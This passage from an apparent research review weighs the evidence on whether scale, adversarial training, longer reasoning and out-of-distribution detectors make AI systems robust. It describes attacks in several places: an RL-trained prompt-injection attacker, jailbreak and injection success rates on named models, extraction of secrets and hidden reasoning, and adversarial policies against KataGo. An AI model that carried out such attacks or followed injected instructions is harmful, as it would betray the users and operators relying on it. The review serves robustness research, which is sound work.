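Panfilov and colleagues warned that their formula could fail for a model trained specifically to attack others, since it might become a much better attacker without scoring higher on exams. OpenAI has since trained such a model. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to train GPT-5.5 to find prompt injections. The training took about as much compute as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. The researchers rewarded the attacker when an injection worked, and rewarded a varied group of defender models for resisting it and finishing their tasks. The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in far more test scenarios than GPT-5.5 or human attackers.

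OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Among leading models, this is the closest public equivalent of the adversarial training that Howe and colleagues studied in small classifiers. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on types of task left out of its robustness training, including all software work. On these tests, the average share of attacks it resisted ranged from just over 50% to 89%. When GPT-Red attacked a series of OpenAI models in unfamiliar scenarios, its success rate fell with each newer model, to below 4% for GPT-5.6.

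These results are good evidence that adversarial training still works on very capable models and carries over to some unfamiliar attacks. They don't show which side gains an advantage when both use more compute, because Wallace and colleagues didn't measure how much more an attacker needs as the defender uses more. In a separate experiment, attack success increased with the number of queries, and did so faster when the attacker could learn from earlier failures. Most of the tests also used attacks from GPT-Red, the model that had supplied the training attacks, so an attacker using different methods might do better. The attacks that people wrote for the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues all failed against GPT-5.6, but they were meant to break earlier models. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

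Comparisons between models in 2026 give little support to the idea that size or general ability is enough to make a model robust. Across the 13 models in the competition, capability was only weakly related to robustness. Attack success ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also highly capable. These comparisons don't separate the effect of scale from that of each company's safety training, which outsiders can't see in detail.

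Tests of smaller open models, whose sizes are public, are also inconclusive. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that, across seven models, attacks tended to succeed less often against larger ones, but the trend was not statistically significant. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters failed 62.0% of the time, twice as often as a Llama model with 3 billion. In *JailBound* (2026), a middle-sized model was the most vulnerable in each of three families.

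Newer models aren't always more robust either. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared three Anthropic models using two kinds of automated jailbreak. The attacks succeeded on 2.72% of harmful requests to Fable 5 and 8.19% of those to its successor, Fable 5.1.

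## Does more computation at the time of use help?

Defenders can also use more inference compute, by letting a game program look further ahead or a language model reason for longer. An operator can raise the amount for a risky task and lower it for a trivial one without retraining the system.

The board game Go is a good first test case because strong Go programs search ahead before every move and the conditions favour the defender. The best programs play far better than any human, and an attacker can only make legal moves. The programs also train against an opponent that is trying to win, so one might expect them to become robust without special effort.

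### A superhuman program with a blind spot

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo follows a promising sequence of moves to a new position, uses the network to evaluate that position, revises its estimates for the moves leading there, and starts again. Each repetition is called a visit, so the number of visits per move measures inference compute. KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits per move.

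Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers assumed they could run that network on any position but could not see its weights.

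The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training took 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. One hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass stopped the attack completely.

The researchers then attacked the patched program and found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

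This adversary used 600 visits per move. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, 82% of 50 games against a million visits, and 72% of 50 games against ten million. Its training took about 14% as much compute as KataGo's, or 10% by a later estimate. Most amateurs can beat the adversary. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from its game records and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

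More search helped KataGo, but slowly. The adversary's odds of winning (its wins divided by its losses) fell from 36 to about 2.6 as the number of visits grew 2,400-fold, so each tenfold increase in search slightly more than halved them. At that pace, cutting the adversary's win rate to 1% would take a further 13-million-fold increase in search, or thereabouts. Ten million visits already take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so KataGo would need more than a thousand years per move. This extrapolation is very rough because the two highest search settings have only 50 games each, but even if those games are interpreted in KataGo's favour, it would still need years per move.

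Search probably helps so little because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, deeper search corrects the mistake only if it reaches the capture.

### Three ways to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, it began winning again with a slightly different version of the same trick.

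In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. One was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, then a new adversary learned to beat KataGo. The other defence replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the older design, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. The table shows how often an adversary trained against each version won.

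| Version of KataGo | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits | 10% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
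| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The share in the last row is so high because the transformer was trained only briefly and because the figure includes the compute used to train the original adversary, which was then trained further against the transformer. That further training took less compute than training the transformer did.

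None of the defences stopped the ring attack, although people find every version of it easy to counter. After nine rounds of training, KataGo could beat all the adversaries it had already faced, but not the next one. Another adversary, trained against the December 2023 version, used a different attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits.

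The defences also didn't reliably make search more useful. Each tenfold increase in search cut the adversary's odds by a factor of about 3.8 for the December 2023 version, compared with 2.2 for the undefended one. But the factor was only about 2.0 for the May 2024 version and 1.8 after the nine rounds. These comparisons use different adversaries, so they don't isolate the effect of each defence.

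More search worked very well against some attacks. One adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version when that version used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues therefore define inference-compute robustness as how fast a program's results against an adversary improve with more search. They compare this with how fast the program improves against a copy of itself with fixed search. By this standard, none of the defended programs did well against the strongest adversaries.

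More search also increases the compute needed to develop an attack. Training an adversary to beat the nine-round version at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much compute as at 256, mainly because KataGo used more compute in every training game. The attacker's compute therefore rose about as fast as the defender's. But the attacker only has to train the adversary once, while the defender has to run the extra search on every move of every game.

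A different change to the network gave better results on a weaker test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) alternated layers that look at small neighbourhoods with transformer layers that look at the whole board. On 24 recorded games by the original adversary, this cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But because the games were fixed, the adversary could not adapt to the new network. KataGo's defences also resisted old attacks, but each failed once someone trained a new adversary against it.

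### Letting a language model reason for longer

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps take more inference compute. Unlike KataGo's search, these steps can include checking which instructions the model should follow.

Zaremba and colleagues varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned and how much effort the attacker spent. In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic or mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model answer with 42, with the correct answer plus one, or with seven times the correct answer. In another test, the model answered questions using a web page that contained hidden instructions to output a particular word.

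Some attacks filled the block with many examples of the wrong behaviour, and others used a language model that learned from its failures and had up to 25 attempts. With a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the target model reasoned for longer, while more effort raised it again. In a few cases the success rate first rose with longer reasoning, apparently because the target model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instruction, such as multiplying its answer by seven.

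The strongest attack required access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial service don't have. It replaced the attacker's words with numbers chosen by gradient descent. When there were enough numbers and they could be any size, the attack succeeded almost every time. Longer reasoning still helped in nearly all the tasks, but even the longest reasoning tested did not remove the weakness.

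People also found the model harder to attack when it reasoned for longer. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between were about equal. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Longer reasoning therefore roughly doubled the work for a human attacker, which is useful but far from enough to make attacks impractical.

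Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. One attack made the model reason less, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Operators could detect this by looking for unusually short reasoning. However, at all but the lowest compute setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues think the model was stuck in unproductive loops. Raising the setting helped on average, but long reasoning did not guarantee that a particular answer was safe.

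### Clear and ambiguous rules

Attack success fell close to zero only in tests with clear rules, where it is easy to check, for example, whether a model answered 42 or ignored a marked block. It is much harder to judge when general information about a crime becomes help in committing it, and even human graders often disagree.

On requests of this kind, the results depended on the attack. Zaremba and colleagues tried 35 known jailbreaks on 60 harmful requests and scored the model on the worst tenth of its responses to each request. By this measure, the model became steadily safer as it reasoned for longer. But another language model that could freely rewrite the requests usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target model reasoned.

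Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes to the rules rather than to a lack of robustness. The attacking model often removed the obvious harmful intent and asked for information with both harmless and harmful uses. The target's rules might allow it to answer, even though the grader counted the answer as a failure. In one example, the grader marked a general discussion of plagiarism as illicit help, though nothing in it was illegal.

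This is a fair account of why longer reasoning didn't help, but it doesn't make the system safe, because an attacker who gets useful information through a gap in the rules still has it. More compute can help a model apply a rule, but someone still has to decide what the rule should be. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who may make better decisions with more time but doesn't write the law.

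They list four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate the parts of its input, so that it can tell data from instructions and knows which instructions take priority.
2. Safety rules exist that set out what the model may do and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows those rules.
4. It can apply them to particular cases, including cases unlike its training data.

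The researchers studied only the fourth condition in their experiments, and they don't claim to have solved it. In the arithmetic tests, they largely met the other three conditions themselves by marking the untrusted text and stating the rule in the prompt.

### When others can see the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of reasoning by making a model answer when it reached its limit and prompting it to continue when it was about to stop early.

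QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, resisted about 35% of prompt injections with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Its resistance to attacks that try to extract a secret from its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. The gains also depended on prompts that explicitly told the models to ignore other instructions. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests; Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% at every length. The attacks were fairly simple, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

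The results reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. Robustness to secret extraction fell by roughly 60%, and robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

They explain this with a simple probability argument. Suppose that some tokens are forbidden, such as those that make up a password, and that an attacker can read the first L tokens of the reasoning. Once a forbidden token has appeared, adding more tokens can't remove it, so the chance of a leak can never fall as L grows. If each token also has at least a chance p of being forbidden, whatever came before it, the earlier formula for at least one failure in n inputs gives

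chance of a leak ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p at one in 10,000, the chance is at least 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000.

The chance of a leak can't fall as the output gets longer, but it needn't approach 100% unless the risk per token never drops below p. If the early tokens lead the model to protect the password, later tokens may carry almost no risk.

The danger also depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants a password or harmful instructions, a leak in the visible reasoning is a failure even when the final answer is safe. Attackers usually use prompt injection to change the model's final answer or action, so Wu and colleagues consider the fall from 90% to below 20% less worrying in practice.

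Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. Some models use tools while they reason, so an injected instruction can cause harm before the final answer. In a simulation, Phi-4-reasoning's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its token limit rose from 100 to 8,000. Attackers can also extract hidden reasoning. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which people did so at least ten times each for o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

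### Reasoning about something the model can't see properly

Longer reasoning helped much less with altered images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool earlier models. McDonald, Lei and colleagues point out in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (2025) that the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39%, even at the highest level of reasoning shown.

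One proposed explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), is that extra inference compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model can follow an instruction about a picture only if it represents the picture well enough. If small changes to the picture make the model represent a beetle as something else, longer reasoning starts from a false description. A model trained on altered pictures may still represent the beetle well enough for the extra reasoning to identify it.

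McDonald and colleagues tested this on three related models that answer questions about images. One had no adversarial training, one had a light version, and one had trained on attacked images throughout. The attacker knew each model's internals and used PGD, the gradient-based attack described earlier, to make the model name a wrong shape, colour or texture. The defence was an instruction to trust a written description over the picture. Repeating the description used more inference compute, though this is a much cruder method than reasoning. The table shows the average number of attack steps needed without the defence and with the description repeated five times.

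| Adversarial training | Changes up to 16/255 | Changes up to 64/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 → 7.0 | 6.2 → 7.4 |
| Light | 18.8 → 27.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 |
| Extensive | No success in 100 steps | 25.4 → 63.2 |

The defence helped the most robust model most, as RICH predicts. It also helped the lightly trained model more when the changes were smaller and the pictures stayed closer to its training data. But making an attack take more steps only delays its success, and an attacker who can run the model can usually run a few dozen more steps.

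McDonald and colleagues also retested the models on the 200 altered pictures, this time asking them to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% for the model without adversarial training, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the extensively trained one. They count only the last two gains as statistically significant. That difference in significance is weaker evidence for RICH than it sounds, because gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points differ by only six pictures. Results from larger models did support their view that size is not the explanation. On a harder version of the test, reasoning raised the accuracy of the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision only from 27.0% to 27.5%.

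Their most direct test used InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning brought little robustness until the researchers adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images. After that, longer reasoning helped substantially. For a picture of a weevil, the retrained model answered correctly, with 28 mentions of the insect's distinctive snout in its reasoning. The original model answered incorrectly, with four mentions of the snout and a statement that it was absent.

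RICH fits the evidence on images reasonably well, and it explains why results with ordinary text might not carry over to images. But McDonald and colleagues infer how close an attack is to the training data from the amount of adversarial training and the size of the changes, rather than measuring it directly, so the hypothesis is hard to apply to a new attack in advance. The Go results fit RICH only partly, since training on ring positions made search more useful in some versions of KataGo but not in others. If RICH is right, inference compute adds to the benefits of adversarial training but can't replace it.

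### Newer reasoning models

Tests on later models show smaller and less consistent benefits than the original o1 experiments did. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that, in the 2025 competition with 1.8 million attempts, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

The same was true of a much newer model facing a stronger attacker. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) used a language model trained to write prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Terra, a version of GPT-5.6. A single attempt succeeded 19.4% of the time when Terra used low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, the rates were 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%. The attacker gained far more from nine extra attempts than the defender did from raising reasoning effort from low to high. The attacker hadn't been retrained for each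 setting, so a tailored attack might have removed even the small benefit of higher effort.

Reasoning can make a small model more vulnerable to prompt injection. In *RedPhys* (2026), prompt injections succeeded against Qwen3.5-9B 54.6% of the time with reasoning off and about 66% with it on, while the success rate of attacks through altered images hardly changed. The medium and high reasoning settings gave almost the same result, but the model wrote only about 6% more at the high setting, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of longer reasoning.

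More reasoning effort does help when the difficulty is recognising what a request is for. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines pieces of a long text. GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, responded safely 7% of the time at low effort, 60% at medium and 76% at high. Its rate of failing to recognise the harm fell from 72.7% to 13.0%. Longer reasoning can therefore help a lot even with harmful requests, if the rule is clear once the model has worked out what the user wants.

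Longer reasoning can also make a model overconfident. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most held up better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. A defence that relies on a model's confidence in its answers had worked for ordinary models, but it failed for the reasoning models because long reasoning had made them overconfident.

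Anthropic's July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5 has some of the most direct comparisons. Anthropic tested several models against prompt injection with reasoning on and off, using attackers that had refined their methods through trial and error. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards.

| Model | Coding: on | Coding: off | Computer use: on | Computer use: off | Web browsing: on | Web browsing: off |
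|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% | 7.14% | 6.21% | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.29% | 2.25% | 6.04% | 0.93% | 1.01% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.41% | 0.54% | 0.39% | 3.70% | 4.30% |

Turning on reasoning more than halved the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding but nearly doubled it in web browsing. It made Sonnet 5 more resistant to attacks in computer use but made little difference elsewhere. For Opus 5, it made little difference in any of the three settings. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the success rate by at least a factor of four in every column, a larger and much more consistent improvement than turning on reasoning.

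## Can a model recognise inputs unlike its training data?

AI systems still fail on some inputs even with larger models, adversarial training and longer reasoning. The optimistic view therefore also relies on out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which flag unfamiliar inputs so that the system can refuse them or pass them to a person.

### A score and a threshold

A detector calculates a score S(x) for each input x, which should be high for inputs like the training data. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, describe the usual rule:

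accept x if S(x) ≥ λ, and flag it otherwise,

where λ is a threshold that lets through 95% of normal inputs. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also get through at this threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores lower than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many unfamiliar inputs. If the scores of normal and unfamiliar inputs form two bell curves of the same width, the two measures correspond as follows.

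| AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 90% |
| 0.80 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

Real scores only roughly follow bell curves, but the conversion can be close. In an ImageNet test by Hassan and colleagues, a detector with an AUROC of 0.953 had an FPR@95 of 22%, compared with 23% from the conversion.

False alarms are also a problem when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and that a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 flags about 75 of them along with 5% of the 9,900 normal inputs. That makes 495 false alarms, or about seven in every eight alarms.

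### Turning a classifier into a detector

Most detectors reuse a classifier that someone has already trained. The classifier gives each class k a number f_k, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ_j e^(f_j).

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest p_k. The idea is that a classifier should spread its probability over several classes when given a picture of something unknown.

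However, the softmax formula keeps only the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 99.95%, and so do logits of 5, −3 and −4, although every number is five lower. The energy score keeps this information:

S_energy(x) = log Σ_j e^(f_j).

It is about 10 in the first case and 5 in the second. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example with a normal picture and an unfamiliar picture of a house number. Their softmax scores were almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. (The paper defines energy with a minus sign, so its figures are negative.)

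The Mahalanobis score uses the classifier's features, the internal numbers z from which it calculates the logits:

S_Maha(x) = −min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and the matrix Σ describes how features normally vary within a class. The score measures the input's distance to the nearest class average, giving more weight to gaps in features that normally vary little. If the features vary independently, a gap of 5 in one feature adds 25 to the distance when that feature normally varies by 1, but only 0.25 when it normally varies by 10.

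A better way of scoring inputs can improve detection a great deal without a larger model. Hassan and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet against four sets of unfamiliar pictures. The average FPR@95 was 65% with MSP and 57% with energy. It fell to 17% when they capped unusually strong signals inside the network and used statistics the network normally discards before its last layer. But their method helped only marginally when the unfamiliar pictures closely resembled the familiar ones.

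Two other approaches change the training. In the first, outlier exposure, engineers collect unfamiliar inputs and train the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes when given one. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that when engineers train the energy score on such examples, the ideal result is equivalent to a classifier that separates the normal data from those particular outliers. How well this training works on other unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the choice of examples. The second approach is to train several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning.

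### When foreign pictures look more likely

A generative model learns how likely each possible input is, but flagging the inputs it rates as unlikely can fail badly as a way to detect unfamiliar data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Glow rated the house numbers as more likely than new CIFAR-10 pictures.

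Glow, a generative model, rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 pictures, even though it was trained on CIFAR-10. House numbers averaged 2.39 bits per colour value and CIFAR-10 pictures 3.46, where fewer bits mean a more likely picture. Over the 3,072 colour values in a picture, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so Glow rated a typical house number as about 2^3,300 times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 picture. Models trained on clothes, faces or ImageNet made similar mistakes, and so did two other types of generative model. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it correctly rated CIFAR-10 pictures as less likely.

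Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this partly to how much the pictures in each set vary. In many dimensions, the most likely point can be very different from a typical one. A standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but almost every sample lies about √3,072, or 55, from it. Pictures that vary less than the training pictures can lie closer to the centre and get a higher likelihood.

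A typicality test is meant to correct this by also flagging inputs that are suspiciously likely. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists results from earlier work for models trained on CIFAR-10. One such test had an AUROC of 0.87 on house numbers but only 0.55 on CIFAR-100, whose pictures are more like those in CIFAR-10. Diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, had the original problem too. Their likelihoods gave an AUROC of 0.09 on house numbers, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

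Even a perfect generative model would not be enough, according to Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | normal),

and a model of normal data supplies only the denominator. In one of their examples, normal values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar values follow one around 2, both with a spread of 1. A perfect model of the normal values rates −2 and 2 as equally strange, although −2 is about 400 times as likely under the normal curve as under the unfamiliar one. Its AUROC is about 0.86. Treating every larger value as stranger would give 0.92, but nobody would know to choose that rule without knowing where the unfamiliar values lie.

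Whether an input counts as unfamiliar also depends on the user's purpose. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is could rate any dog as 100 times stranger than any cat, which is useless to someone who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats.

### Evidence that larger models help

Researchers distinguish far out-of-distribution (far-OOD) inputs, which look very different from the training data, from near-OOD inputs, which look similar to it. Under the OpenOOD protocol, a common set of tests described in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), house numbers and textures are far from CIFAR-10, while CIFAR-100 is near. Far-OOD detection was good by 2021, when some methods reached an AUROC of almost 0.99 in telling CIFAR-100 from house numbers. The best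 AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 was only about 0.85. These two sets share no classes, but some of their classes are similar, such as buses and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 and cars and other trucks in CIFAR-10.

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raised this to 0.96. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, trained it further to classify CIFAR-100, and then used the Mahalanobis score. With MSP, the same model reached 0.92. By the bell-curve conversion, going from 0.85 to 0.96 cuts the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted from 57% to about 20%. The researchers themselves scored about 0.96 on a similar task, though they had to remember only the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

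The improvement also depended on the model's design, and higher accuracy on normal pictures doesn't explain it. A ResNet pretrained on the same images was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100 than one of the transformers (91.6% compared with 91.0%), but its AUROC was lower (0.90 compared with 0.96).

Prior knowledge of the unfamiliar inputs helped even more. One example of each unfamiliar class raised the AUROC to 0.987, and ten raised it to 0.995. For CLIP, which matches pictures to text, adding only the names of the CIFAR-10 classes raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.95. These methods suit an operator who can predict which unfamiliar inputs are likely.

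Fort and colleagues also trained a classifier on DNA from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested whether it could flag DNA from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Pretraining on unlabelled DNA helped raise the best AUROC from 0.66 to 0.77. This is a fairer test of novelty than the image experiments, because the pretraining data left out the classes used in the final test, whereas ImageNet-21k contains many images of cars, trucks and frogs. An AUROC of 0.77 would still mean accepting roughly 70% of the unfamiliar DNA.

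*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) tested how well a much larger model, ViT-22B, could tell ImageNet pictures from pictures in Places365, a collection of scenes such as streets and kitchens. With MSP, ViT-22B had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for ViT-L, which has about 300 million parameters. By the conversion, a model about 70 times the size would reduce the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted only from 62% to 49%.

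Barkley and colleagues (2026) make the best recent case for scale. They used pretrained models without changing them. Their simplest detector needs no labels. It calculates a single average and spread of the features over all normal inputs, then measures the Mahalanobis distance from that average. They also built ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the features and checks whether the pattern around each input is typical. The table shows the simple detector's AUROC with three sizes of DINOv3, a family of vision models trained without labels.

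| Normal pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

The larger models did much better on SSB-hard and NINCO, two near-OOD sets. The choice of detector also mattered less as the models grew. The gap between the two detectors' average AUROC on these sets shrank from 0.093 with the small model to 0.005 with the large one. With ReSCOPED, the large model reached an AUROC of 0.943 at telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, close to the fine-tuned model from Fort and colleagues.

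However, larger models were slightly worse on house numbers, and they are still far from reliable on the hardest sets. Barkley and colleagues don't report FPR@95 for pictures, but the large model's average AUROC of 0.887 on SSB-hard and NINCO would correspond to accepting about 47% of the unfamiliar pictures.

### Odd features and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues argue that detectors should measure whether an input came from a different source than the training data, but that the usual ones measure other things. MSP and energy measure how unsure a classifier is about which known label to choose, and the Mahalanobis score measures how unusual an input's features are.

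Their main example is a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. It learns whatever separates cats from dogs, but training doesn't require it to learn what separates both from aeroplanes. If it has learned that pointed shapes indicate a cat, it may confidently label an aeroplane "cat" because of the tail fin. The features may lack the information that would reveal the mistake, in which case no score calculated from them can recover it.

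Li and colleagues produced a similar failure by training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showing it dogs. The features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

They then tested 14 models on three sets of unfamiliar pictures, with ImageNet as the normal data. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for the three other scores based on logits, including energy, so a typical detector of this kind accepted most of the unfamiliar pictures as normal. On pictures of striped textures, the scores did about as well as guessing.

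These detectors can also mistake normal pictures for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug, so more than one label is reasonable. The classifier rightly has low confidence on these pictures, even though they come from the same source as its training data. When Li and colleagues compared only these pictures with unfamiliar ones, the logit-based scores had an AUROC of around 0.6.

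An "oracle" can separate the limits of the score from the limits of the features. It is a linear classifier trained on examples of both the normal and the unfamiliar features, so it has information that a real detector lacks. The difference between its AUROC and 1 is counted as error that no score can remove. This error shrank very slowly as models grew. Even for the largest DINOv2 model, it was above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of near-OOD pictures.

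Real detectors did worse than the oracle, mainly because they had no information about which features to use. Picking the most useful directions in the features by looking at the unfamiliar pictures raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar pictures made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them in advance.

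Outlier exposure has the same problem. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. In another, outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets but cut accuracy by over 10% on pictures that showed the familiar classes in a different form. Making a model unsure about unusual inputs can therefore undo some of its robustness to covariate shift.

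More data can arguably make ensembles worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The warning sign is disagreement between the models, which occurs when limited data leaves several answers open. As more normal data rules out some of those answers, the models come to agree, and they may stop disagreeing on unfamiliar inputs too. With unlimited data they would never disagree, so there would be no warning even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

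Li and colleagues illustrated this with a related method that represents uncertainty about the weights of a network's last layer. As they added more pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse and approached that of a single model. Ensembles of whole networks may not behave the same way, because networks that agree on all normal inputs can still disagree on unusual ones. In the ViT-22B study, adding ensemble layers lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.86, but the researchers suspect this was because they added the layers only at the final stage of training.

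### How well does the objection hold up?

The argument about cats and dogs is convincing for a classifier trained only on those two classes. It applies less well to a model such as DINOv3, whose training on a huge variety of pictures favours representing aeroplanes differently from animals. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. In their tests on ImageNet-OOD, the FPR@95 of the energy score fell from about 85% for the smallest ResNet to 47% for the largest DINOv2 model.

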